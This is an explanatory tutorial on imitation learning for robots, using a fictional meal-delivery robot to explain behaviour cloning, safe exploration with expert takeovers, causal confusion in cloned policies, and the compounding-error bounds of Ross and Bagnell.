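# Learning from demonstrations and expert takeovers instead of trial and error

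## What copying an expert spares the learner, and what it requires

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot or a program that chooses actions) learns a skill from an expert's behaviour. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Engineers train robots, vehicles, game-playing programs and language models both ways, and often combine the two. An agent that copies an expert may never have to take a bad action to find out that it is bad, as it would have to in reinforcement learning.

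### Policies, states and runs

Imagine a small wheeled robot that carries meals from a shop to the flats upstairs. It rides the lift, then follows a gallery past a stairwell with no gate. It picks a speed and a steering angle every half second, so a delivery lasting a little over eight minutes takes 1,000 decisions.

The robot is fictional but realistic. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that Woowa Brothers, the company behind the Korean delivery service Baemin, runs more than 20 delivery robots around a store in Seoul and is exploring deliveries into apartment buildings and to individual doorsteps. The 99.2% is a share of distance, although the title says journeys. The share of journeys completed without help could be a good deal lower, since a journey with even one short intervention doesn't count. The fleet covers more than 7,000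 kilometres a month, so the remaining 0.8% comes to about 56 kilometres a month with a person involved.

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position and speed, a wet floor, or a child about to come round the corner. The robot has only *observations*, the camera images and sensor readings that cover part of the state. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action from its observations. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes a policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, and replaces $s$ with the observation when the agent lacks the full state. One run of the policy, or *rollout*, produces a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of decisions in that sequence, which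 is 1,000 for the delivery robot.

Each action in that sequence helps determine the next state. If a robot steers five centimetres too far to the left, the next image it receives will be different, and it must choose its next action based on that image. A program that sorts photographs, by contrast, can mislabel one without affecting which photograph comes next.

Training the robot by reinforcement learning requires somebody to write down a reward, such as points for each delivered meal and a deduction for each bump. When the robot learns from an expert instead, somebody drives it with a joystick while a recorder stores every observation and the action the driver chose. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of copying, then trains the network to predict the driver's action from the observation. This spares the robot trial and error, and it spares the engineer from having to define a reward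 for behaviour that is often easier to show than to score. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The same applies to how much room to leave a neighbour with a walking stick.

### What learning by trying costs

Without an expert, the delivery robot would have to learn about the stairwell by exploring on its own. A model-free agent, which does not build a model to predict consequences, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one and learned from the result. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the basic problem with reinforcement learning in the real world. Researchers let Atari agents die millions of times as the agents learn to master a game because those deaths do no harm, but the delivery robot has only one body.

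A better algorithm does not remove the difficulty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information that distinguishes them. No method can guarantee a good outcome or do better than choosing at random. But if the agent sees a mentor who knows the answer choose just once, it can pick the right action.

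In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep testing everything. They prove that, unless the environment offers a way to secure near-maximal reward forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer reach anything that would destroy it. An agent therefore can't both explore exhaustively and stay safe in a world where it can be destroyed, for example by falling down a stairwell. The theorem doesn't predict what will happen to delivery robots, because none has such a broad guarantee and the result doesn't apply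 to a robot that stops exploring.

Plaut and Liévano-Karim's group describe three ways to deal with the risk of fatal errors: assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it enough knowledge in advance to avoid the fatal ones, or let it ask for help. The first is the most common, and it is often reasonable. Gao and colleagues describe a robot system, SERL, that learned assembly and cable routing on real hardware in 25 to 50 minutes with near-perfect success, and a four-legged robot that learned to get up, stand and walk in an hour. Dropping a cable does little harm, and a robot that can get up can recover from a fall. When errors are this minor, the reasons to use an expert are convenience and speed rather than safety.

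Simulation extends the same idea, since a simulated robot can fall down a stairwell repeatedly without doing any damage. But the simulated gallery has to resemble the real one. Saunders and colleagues thought the weak point was people, because their reactions to a machine are hard to simulate and their presence is what makes the task dangerous.

### Who risks the failure

A learner taught by an expert can still end up in the stairwell, depending on who chooses the actions while the training data are collected. There are three arrangements.

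Under *demonstration only*, the learner never acts during training. A person drives the robot along the gallery fifty times, and the network trains afterwards on a computer. Any risk during the demonstrations is handled by someone who knows how to drive. Engineers can even collect examples of recovery without letting the learner act. *PredActor* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, cites a method called DART that perturbs the demonstrations so that the data include corrections. But this arrangement only postpones the learner's first mistake until its first solo run, when any deviation from the human driver can be unsafe, as Saunders and colleagues warn.

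In *guarded practice*, the learner acts while an expert stands ready to take over before something goes wrong. Learner drivers practise this way beside a licensed driver, as do self-driving cars with a safety driver. The learner's own actions lead it into situations that recordings of a competent driver mostly lack, and the expert helps it recover. Whether the learner ever fails depends as much on the expert's attention and reflexes as on the learner's policy.

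The remaining possibility is *practice with tolerated failures*, in which the learner acts, some runs go wrong, and people accept this because they can put things right again. Reinforcement learning with resets belongs here. So does basic DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions. Those labels come too late to stop the robot from hitting a flowerpot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has a sensible rule for when to allow such practice, which it calls bounded exploration. The agent may run freely in a region where even its worst action is recoverable or limited in harm. For the delivery robot, that region might be an empty hall on the ground floor.

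*PredActor* distinguishes three design choices that people sometimes confuse: who visits the state, who supplies the training label, and whether the sample is stored. Only the first determines who can fall down the stairs. In DAgger, the robot can still fall even though the expert supplies every label, because the robot visits states itself.

### Ordinary failure and catastrophe

Everyone can try again after an ordinary failure, such as when the robot stops in front of a closed door, scrapes a wall, or arrives with cold soup. A *catastrophe* is a failure that nobody can undo, or one that is unacceptable even once.

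The two halves of that definition come from different sources and cover slightly different cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the word for any irreparable harm, including smaller incidents such as the crash of a robotic vehicle. Saunders and colleagues use it for any action the human overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may not hit pedestrians. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead reserves the term for actions orders of magnitude worse than the rest. The definition needs both halves because some harms, such as a pedestrian's broken wrist, are reparable on a strict reading, yet no operator could accept them.

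A count of failures can easily miss the important one. In October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot then drove away, so an operator who counted only wrecked robots or missing meals might have recorded no failure.

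With ordinary failures, it makes sense to average the losses over many runs, because good runs compensate for bad ones. For catastrophes, Plaut, Zhu and Russell multiply instead. They define the payoff of each decision as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given none so far, so the product over all steps is the chance of getting through the run. If the delivery robot avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each of 1,000 decisions, its chance of completing the run is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. For a 99% chance, the risk per decision can be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

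Real danger is less evenly spread than that. If only the ten decisions nearest the stairwell can send the robot down it, a risk of 1 in 1,000 at each of those ten gives the same 99% chance of a run without a fall. That still isn't good enough, because at twenty deliveries a day, a 1% risk per run means a fall every five days on average.

Whether a failure is catastrophic depends partly on the building. With a gate across the stairwell, the robot bumps into the gate instead of falling down the stairs, and it may learn from the bump. Where a gate is cheap, fitting one is probably a better use of time than improving the policy.

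### What the expert has to bring

Copying requires an expert that can already do the task. The expert is often a person, but Santana also allows a scripted controller or an already trained policy. The expert doesn't have to be perfect, but the learner is trained to match the expert rather than to do the task well. Human drivers overshoot turns, hesitate and jerk the stick, and a learner that copies them faithfully does the same.

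Even when nobody can do a task well, people may still be able to tell a good run from a bad one. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) calls this evaluative feedback and notes that it requires the ability to judge performance but no expertise in the task. But a score does not specify which action would have been better, so the robot has to find that out by acting. Stopping a failure can also take less skill than demonstrating the task. In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer only had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and supply an action that averted it.

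The expert must also not rely on anything the learner cannot observe. Suppose the driver walks behind the robot and brakes on hearing footsteps on the stairs. If the robot has no microphone, the recording pairs an image of an empty gallery with a hard brake, while on other days the same image goes with full speed. Training cannot separate the two cases because the difference between them is not in the data, so the copy will brake at random or settle on a useless speed in between. Gao and colleagues report the same limit for student policies that learn from a simulated teacher with access to hidden information: the student cannot recover what its own observations do not identify. Driving from another room through the robot's own cameras avoids most of this problem but makes the driving harder. Giving the learner a memory of recent observations helps when the missing fact was visible a moment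 ago.

In guarded practice, the expert must also act in time. A supervisor who needs one second to notice and react misses two of the robot's decisions. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot rolls a metre and a half in that time and still has to brake, so the supervisor must step in while the robot looks merely careless. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down for the human overseer, but nobody can slow down a gallery full of neighbours. Stepping in at the last moment is also too late for some errors. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames before the lost point. A supervisor who is quick enough for any single decision may still have too many to check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists both the number of actions and their speed as reasons why human oversight may fail. An expert who records demonstrations in advance, or labels a run after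 it has ended, does not have to react while the robot is moving.

All of this takes work, which does not necessarily stop when the robot goes into service. The fieldwork in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots in public space, found operators monitoring on site, people intervening in the street, and shop staff loading the robots and answering their alerts, even though customers would have called the robots autonomous.

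### The question

Such a robot must come to perform about as well as the expert, with no catastrophe on the way, and it must also need the expert less and less. Avoiding failure is not enough, because a robot that never falls only because a supervisor catches it at the edge of the stairwell every afternoon still can't be left alone.

Plaut and colleagues, in the paper with the Heaven-or-Hell problem, formalize this by requiring that the agent's average shortfall against its mentor go to zero as $T$ grows, along with the rate at which it asks the mentor for help. They proved that an algorithm can meet both requirements in an environment with irreversible errors and no resets, under standard assumptions of online-learning theory and the additional assumption that what the mentor did in one state is a good guide to what to do in similar states. That additional assumption could fail in a real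 building, since a gallery with a gate across the stairwell and the same gallery with the gate open can look very much alike to a camera at knee height.

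## Recording demonstrations and training the first policy

Driving the delivery robot with a joystick to record demonstrations is a simple form of *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Robot arms need more elaborate controls. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, had operators use virtual-reality devices to control a two-armed robot as it folded laundry. In other laboratories, the operator moves a *leader* arm by hand, and a second arm of the same build copies its motion.

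Operators can record demonstrations without a robot by using a hand-held gripper with a camera on it. Software works out the gripper's path from the video. Xu and colleagues gathered about 1,000 hours of demonstrations this way, in more than 200 homes and with 5,000 different garments, far more variety than one robot in a laboratory would provide. But a human wrist moves differently from a robot's, and the robot's arm does not appear in the video.

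*FOMI* (2026) compares teleoperation with robot-free recording using a force-feedback device. With 25 demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 70.5% of trials after teleoperation and 42.0% after robot-free recording. The device was about twice as fast, at 17.8 demonstrations in ten minutes against 8.4, but half an hour of teleoperation still gave better results than half an hour with the device, which produced about 50 demonstrations and 59.1% success. An hour with the device, or about 100 demonstrations, gave 78.4%. *TouchBridge* (2026), which converts recordings of people into robot demonstrations, reports a smaller gap, with 72.5% success against 77.5% for the same number of teleoperated demonstrations.

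The easiest recordings to collect are logs from machines that people already drive. A car can store its camera images and the driver's steering during an ordinary commute. Nobody has to stage a demonstration, but most of the log will be uneventful, and it will include the driver's bad habits.

### What a recording contains

Xu and colleagues' robot records a row of data 30 times a second. Each row holds the images from three cameras, 89 numbers describing the robot's body (such as joint positions, speeds and forces), and the operator's 25 commands. Each stretch of the recording also has a written label, such as "fold clothes". Their 531.7 hours of teleoperation come to about 57 million rows. For the delivery robot, a row would hold a camera image, the current speed, the destination, and the speed and steering angle the driver chose.

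People then check the recordings. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark, has 100 demonstrations for each of 18 tasks, all inspected by hand. For *Teleopit* (2026), a teleoperation system for humanoid robots, operators put a bottle in a box 100 times and kept the 96 successes.

### The training objective

Behaviour cloning breaks the recordings up into separate pairs of an observation $o_t$ and the expert's action $a_t$, then looks for the policy that makes the expert's actions most probable. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write this as

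$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(o_t, a_t)} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t).$$

A computer draws a small batch of pairs, compares the network's predictions with the recorded actions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The engineer has to decide how to measure the policy's error. Suppose first that the robot has only four actions: stop, straight on, left and right. The obvious measure is a *classification loss*, which counts 1 whenever the policy and the driver disagree. This is the error rate people care about, but it can't guide training because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Engineers therefore train with the *log loss*, $-\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, which is 0.11 if the network gave the driver's action a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Both measures treat the actions as unrelated categories,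 so if the actions included a slight left and a sharp left, the two would be equally wrong when the driver went straight.

For continuous actions such as steering angles and speeds, the traditional loss is the *squared error*, $\lVert \pi(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$. Minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the log loss under the assumption that the expert's actions scatter around one correct value in a bell curve of fixed width. That assumption is reasonable for a driver with a slightly shaky hand, but it fails when there are two correct values.

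### Two ways round a pram

Suppose a pram stands in the middle of the gallery. In half of the demonstrations the driver passes it on the left, steering at −20 degrees, and in the other half on the right, at +20 degrees. The image is the same each time. Any angle between −15 and +15 degrees hits the pram. If the network predicts the angle $p$, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+20)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-20)^2 = p^2 + 400,$$

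which is smallest at $p = 0$. The robot drives straight into the pram. If the driver prefers the left seven times out of ten, the best prediction is −8 degrees, which also hits it. More demonstrations won't help, because the average is the correct solution to this training problem.

Training with absolute error, $|p - a|$, teaches the network to predict the median instead of the mean. This works in the seven-out-of-ten case, where the median is −20 degrees, but in the even case every angle from −20 to +20 has the same error. Dividing the range of angles into bins and training with the log loss works better. In the even case, the network puts half its probability on −20 and half on +20, and the robot can pick either. However, the robot can't steer more finely than the width of a bin. With many joints, a network that picks each command separately may also combine the left arm's motion from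 one solution with the right arm's motion from another.

*Diffusion* and *flow* policies keep the actions continuous and still represent both choices. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, set out the flow version. Training takes a demonstrated action $a$, draws random noise $z$ and mixes the two:

$$I_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau) z,$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the action). The network $b_\theta$ receives the observation, the mixture and $\tau$, and predicts the direction from the noise to the action by minimising

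$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert b_\theta(I_\tau, \tau, o) - (a - z) \rVert^2 .$$

To choose an action, the robot starts from fresh random noise and follows the predicted direction in a few small steps (Pan and colleagues use nine). A diffusion policy is similar, but its network learns to predict the noise added to an action, and the robot removes the predicted noise step by step.

The loss is still a squared error, so the network still predicts an average, but only over the actions that could have produced the mixture it receives. For example, steering can be rescaled so that left is −1 and right is +1, with standard normal noise. If the mixture is 0.3 at $\tau = 0.5$, there is a 77% chance that it came from the right-hand action, so the prediction is a compromise that leans right. If the mixture is 0.3 at $\tau = 0.9$, the chance is practically 100%, and the prediction points straight at +1. The robot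 passes the pram on the right if the starting noise is positive and on the left if it is negative.

After the first swerve, the camera shows the pram off to one side, and only one way around it makes sense. *MARS Policy* (2026) therefore uses randomness only at ambiguous decision points and plain regression everywhere else.

Pan and colleagues tested whether flow policies beat policies trained with squared error because human demonstrations contain distinct alternative actions for the same situation. They gave both kinds of policy the same network architecture and found little support for this explanation across 28 benchmarks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, and those required high precision rather than a choice between alternatives. Even at points chosen for their ambiguity, the flow policy's samples formed a single cluster. They also replaced each sampled action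 with the average of 64 samples, which should sharply reduce success if the samples fell into two separate clusters. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on a pushing task and from 80% to 76% on hanging up a tool.

Their explanation is that camera images have so many dimensions, and demonstrations are so few, that two recordings rarely show conflicting actions for nearly the same image, so the network can learn one action for each. They attribute flow policies' advantage on precise tasks to refining the action in several steps and adding noise during training. Lazzati and colleagues also saw little sign of multiple modes in the diffusion policies they trained. *MOSS* (2026) points out that even when the data contain several modes, generation can blur or lose them. The problem in the pram example is therefore a real risk with squared error, but switching to a flow policy isn't guaranteed to avoid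 it.

### What makes demonstrations good

The variety of situations in the demonstrations matters a great deal. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), a policy cloned from 100 real demonstrations of picking objects off a moving belt succeeded in 16 of 24 trials under the conditions it had seen. With red lighting, a faster belt or new objects, it succeeded in 10 of 26, including only 2 of 8 under the red light. The best mixture of those 100 demonstrations with 1,500 simulated ones raised the scores to 23 of 24 in the familiar conditions and 20 of 26 in the new ones. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues, who found that the number of different environments and objects matters more than the number of demonstrations in each. Ten trips in each of ten buildings will probably teach the delivery robot more than a hundred trips along one gallery.

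Laboratories disagree more about variety between operators. Xu and colleagues write a standard procedure for every sub-task, covering how to arrange the objects and do the work. The *RoboDojo* team used four operators per task to avoid copying one person's quirks. The two approaches are compatible if operators vary the situation but agree on the method, because the policy then has no conflicting methods to average. Inconsistent methods can hurt training. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded operators with different strategies, and on a mug-swapping task one of their policies got worse at first as they added demonstrations, catching up only with much more data.

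Pauses are a less obvious defect. In Cowling's demonstrations of a small arm putting a ball in a basket, the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving, and a policy cloned from such demonstrations learns to wait too. In a follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), Cowling reports that one type of policy never left its starting pose in 96% of rollouts. After he cut the idle openings from the training data, that fell to 9%.

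Demonstrations are also bad when the expert acts on something the learner can't observe, like the footsteps that made the driver in the previous section brake. Human reaction time causes a milder version of the same problem. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues could predict a person's action best from the image ten steps earlier, probably because people respond to what they saw a moment ago.

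Memory is harder to deal with. In one task from Sobol Mark and colleagues, the robot has to put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then press a button. A policy that received only the current images sometimes pressed the button after one handful, because those images didn't show which handful it had just finished. The obvious fix is to give the network past images as well.

### Causal confusion

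That repair often makes the clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why with two cloned drivers. One network sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, so the first network can learn to brake when the light is on. Both networks have low error on the recordings, but the first drives badly on the road because it doesn't start braking until the light is on, which only happens once it is already braking.

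De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*. The clone fails because it has mistaken something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. Checking the clone against recordings cannot expose the mistake, since the expert was driving in all of them and the light always matched the expert's action. The light becomes unreliable only when the clone's own actions determine whether it is on.

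To demonstrate the effect in a controlled setting, the researchers added the previous action to the input in five simulated tasks. In the Atari game Pong, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the clones reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, which were not used in training. But the clones given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the clone given the extra number scored lower in the game even though its held-out loss was lower.

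A policy can predict held-out actions better than another and still drive worse. Wang and colleagues trained two driving policies in a realistic video game, one of which had access to the car's recent path. That policy predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove about half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

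The most common form of the problem is a clone that repeats its own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who brakes throughout a red light and accelerates when it turns green. Repeating the last action is correct at every step except the one when the light changes, but a car that follows this rule never leaves the light. If the delivery robot's driver changes speed or direction ten times in 1,000 decisions, the rule is 99% accurate, yet a robot that follows it stays parked outside the shop.

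Wen and colleagues looked for this in six simulated walking and reaching tasks. They gave each clone two consecutive observations but not the previous action, although that action could be inferred from the two observations. Then they trained a second network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, it predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the expert's. For a one-legged hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform. Some clones trained to make a robot run never started to move.

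According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), researchers have called this failure the "copycat" problem, the "inertia" problem and causal confusion. Causal confusion is the broader term, because it can also occur in a clone that receives no history. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn where the bowl is, and reach for the wrong place when somebody moves the bowl.

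De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which inputs matter. They train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs switched off, then compare subsets in one of two ways. They either ask the expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions, or run the candidate policies and see which earns the most reward. Running the policies worked better and took only tens of episodes on the two simplest tasks, while asking the expert was ineffective on the Atari games. But running a policy that ignores the wrong input is trial and error, which is a problem for anyone who wants a learner that never fails. Wen and colleagues avoid this with a method that needs only the recordings. They train the network to discard information about the last action, except where it helps to predict the next one.

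Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found the opposite fault in recent diffusion policies, which depended too little on past actions. They trained the network to predict past actions alongside future ones and reported a threefold improvement for policies with long histories. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) retested the method with mixed results, and attributed part of the gain to freezing the image-processing part of the network rather than to predicting past actions. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing did substantial harm. The effect seems to depend on the task and the architecture, so neither technique is a safe default.

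Using past observations is still difficult on real robots. Across four tasks that require memory, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that policies with only the current view succeeded 14.4% of the time on average, and policies with a history of images 12.8%. Past-action prediction raised the average to 31.8%. Their own method reached 53.6%. It uses a separate vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, and shows the policy only those moments from the history.

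They also trained the network on a password-typing task to report how many buttons it had already pressed, which is exactly what it needs to remember. Its accuracy rose on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and task success fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the problem is what the recordings cover. A policy that fumbles a button produces a history unlike any in the recordings, and whatever pattern the network used to count presses no longer holds.

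### Why low held-out error doesn't mean success

In most of machine learning, engineers choose between models by their error on held-out data. Doing the same for robot policies would be convenient, because each test on a real robot takes minutes and somebody has to reset the scene. In a follow-up study, Cowling checked how well this works by scoring 82 trained networks on 25 held-out demonstrations and comparing the scores with 930 rollouts on the arm. The networks came from four families: ACT and Diffusion Policy, which he trained from scratch, and SmolVLA and π0.5, two vision-language-action models that other groups had pretrained on large robot datasets.

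The Diffusion Policy that hardly ever left its starting pose had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. The held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this problem, because the operator always moved eventually. The idle frames at the start even lower the held-out error of a policy that does nothing.

Within each family, networks with lower error succeeded more often, but only because more demonstrations improve both error and success. Among networks trained on the same demonstrations, error had no detectable relation to success. Four SmolVLA networks that differed only in their random seed had errors within about 1% of each other, yet they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts.

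The held-out error does help predict how well a policy performs once the arm moves. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost equal held-out errors and almost equal success among rollouts that started, 71% and 73%. But SmolVLA often failed to start, so it succeeded in only 38% of all rollouts. As a simple extra check, Cowling suggests showing the policy the opening images to see whether its predicted actions would move the arm. The study covers one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the recordings, so the exact figures won't carry over to other robots.

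An average over all frames also doesn't show which mistakes matter. The copycat car makes only one error per traffic light, but it makes it at the moment when the action matters. The direction of an error can matter as much as its timing. Pan and colleagues found that flow and regression policies had about the same held-out error on the tool-hanging task, but flow succeeded in 78% of trials and regression in 58%. When the researchers disturbed the robot's state, the flow policy's actions stayed closer to what an expert might do.

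Held-out loss can be misleading for diffusion and flow policies. The training loss measures how well the network corrects noisy actions at every noise level, not the quality of the final action. In Cowling's runs, the held-out loss rose two- to fivefold during training while the error of the actions themselves stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping when the held-out loss began to rise would have ended every run at the first checkpoint.

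### What cloning alone achieves

That leaves rollouts as the evidence. These results from 2026 all come from real robots whose policies learned the task from demonstrations alone.

| Source | Task | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowling | Ball into basket, ACT | 12; 100 | 1 of 40; 37 of 40 |
| Cowling | Ball into basket, π0.5 | 12; 25 | 16 of 40; 28 of 40 |
| *Teleopit* | Humanoid puts bottle in box | 96 | 18 of 20 (ACT); 19 of 20 (GR00T N1.7, a pretrained model) |
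| *TouchBridge* | Four dexterous tasks | 60 per task | 77.5% |
| *FOMI* | Contact-rich tasks | 100 per task, robot-free | 78.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Folding clothes | 30; 120; 160 hours | 34%; 84%; 82% |

A hundred ball demonstrations at 17 seconds each take less than half an hour to record, while the clothes took 120 hours and reached a lower success rate. Cloth can lie in far more ways than a ball. Pretraining helps most when demonstrations are scarce. The pretrained π0.5 was far ahead of ACT at 12 demonstrations, but it then levelled off near 70% and ACT overtook it. The details of training can matter more than pretraining or the number of demonstrations. When Cowling adapted π0.5 with a method that takes less compute and changes less than 0.1% of its weights, it succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts, compared with 130 of 200 for a method that changes more of them.

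Even the best of these results, 37 successes in 40 attempts, would be poor for a delivery service. At that rate, 92.5%, a robot making twenty deliveries a day would fail at one or two of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%. Projects with larger training sets don't show how far cloning alone can go, because the biggest ones tend to add other data. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeMaVLA*, pretrained a clothes-folding model on about 5,000 hours of demonstrations, then also trained it on human corrections of its failures.

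Xu and colleagues' curve is the best hint that success levels off as demonstrations are added. The last 40 hours of demonstrations brought no improvement, even though the policy still failed about one time in six. Their tests included slightly different garments and starting positions, and they say that a policy with 85% success in these tests exceeds 95% under the conditions it trained on. They attribute the remaining failures to states that the policy reaches only through its own actions. One flat stretch on one task can't prove this explanation, but if it is right, many more hours of flawless folding would not show the robot what to do after it drops a sleeve.

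## Estimating how fast small errors will grow

Before a clone first runs on its own, an engineer wants to know how much harm can follow when its mistakes take it off the demonstrated path. The engineer can start by measuring how often the clone's action differs from the expert's on held-out demonstrations. But at the same error rate, a delivery robot could do the wrong thing for half a second of a delivery or for more than a third of it.

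### The quadratic bound

Suppose each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every half-second in which the delivery robot does something it shouldn't. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability per decision that the clone's action differs from the driver's, averaged over the states that the *driver* visits. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the clone's total cost over a run of $T$ decisions can exceed the driver's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$.

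The derivation follows the run up to the first mistake. Until then, the clone is in the same states as the driver would be, so $\varepsilon$ applies. If the error rate is constant, the chance that the clone has made a mistake by decision $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. After a mistake, the robot may be in states that the driver never visited, where nobody has measured its error rate. The proof therefore assumes the worst, that every decision from then on costs 1. Adding up over the run gives

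$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon \le T^2\varepsilon .$$

The full $T^2\varepsilon$ covers tasks in which the mistakes come mostly at the start, where each one can spoil nearly the whole run.

For the delivery robot, take $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$. The bound is then 1,000, which is every decision in the run, so it rules nothing out. With a constant error rate, the exact figure for a robot that never repairs its first mistake is

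$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right) \approx 368 .$$

If the robot repairs each mistake at once, the expected number of wrong steps is only $T\varepsilon = 1$. The gap between the two cases widens with the length of the run:

| Decisions in the run | Expected wrong steps, first mistake never repaired | Expected wrong steps, each mistake repaired at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
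| 500 | 107 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

When errors go unrepaired, doubling the run from 100 to 200 decisions nearly quadruples the damage. The growth slows later because most runs have already gone wrong. The error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 50,000 to reduce the unrepaired figure for 1,000 decisions to 10.

A better proof can't remove the square in general, because in some problems the total error does grow that way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) points to such problems, including one it credits to Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. During training the previous item is always correct, but afterwards the program must use its own last prediction. With the delivery robot's numbers, the formula for this example gives about 284 wrong predictions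 out of 1,000.

### Recoverability

The difference between 368 wrong steps and 1 comes entirely from what happens after a mistake. Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Gordon measures this with a quantity $u$, usually called *recoverability*. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. A small $u$ means that the expert can recover from any mistake with little added cost.

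If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits, the learner's extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. To see why, imagine a series of deliveries in which the driver takes over at different moments. In the first, the driver steers the whole way. In the next, the robot makes one decision before the driver takes over, then two, and so on until the robot makes all 1,000. Each delivery differs from the one before it by a single robot decision, followed by the driver. That decision differs from the driver's with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and when it does, it adds at most $u$. In symbols, with $J$ for the total cost of a run and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then handing over to the expert,

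$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[Q^*(s,\pi)-Q^*(s,\pi^*)\big]\le uT\varepsilon ,$$

where $\pi$ is the learner, $\pi^*$ the expert, and $d_\pi^t$ the distribution of the states that the learner reaches at decision $t$.

Tasks have a small $u$ when the expert can recover within a few steps. Examples include steering down the middle of a wide corridor and folding a towel, which the operator can shake out and start again. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. Proofs of such worst cases often use a state that never appears in the demonstrations and that nobody can leave, such as the bottom of the stairwell.

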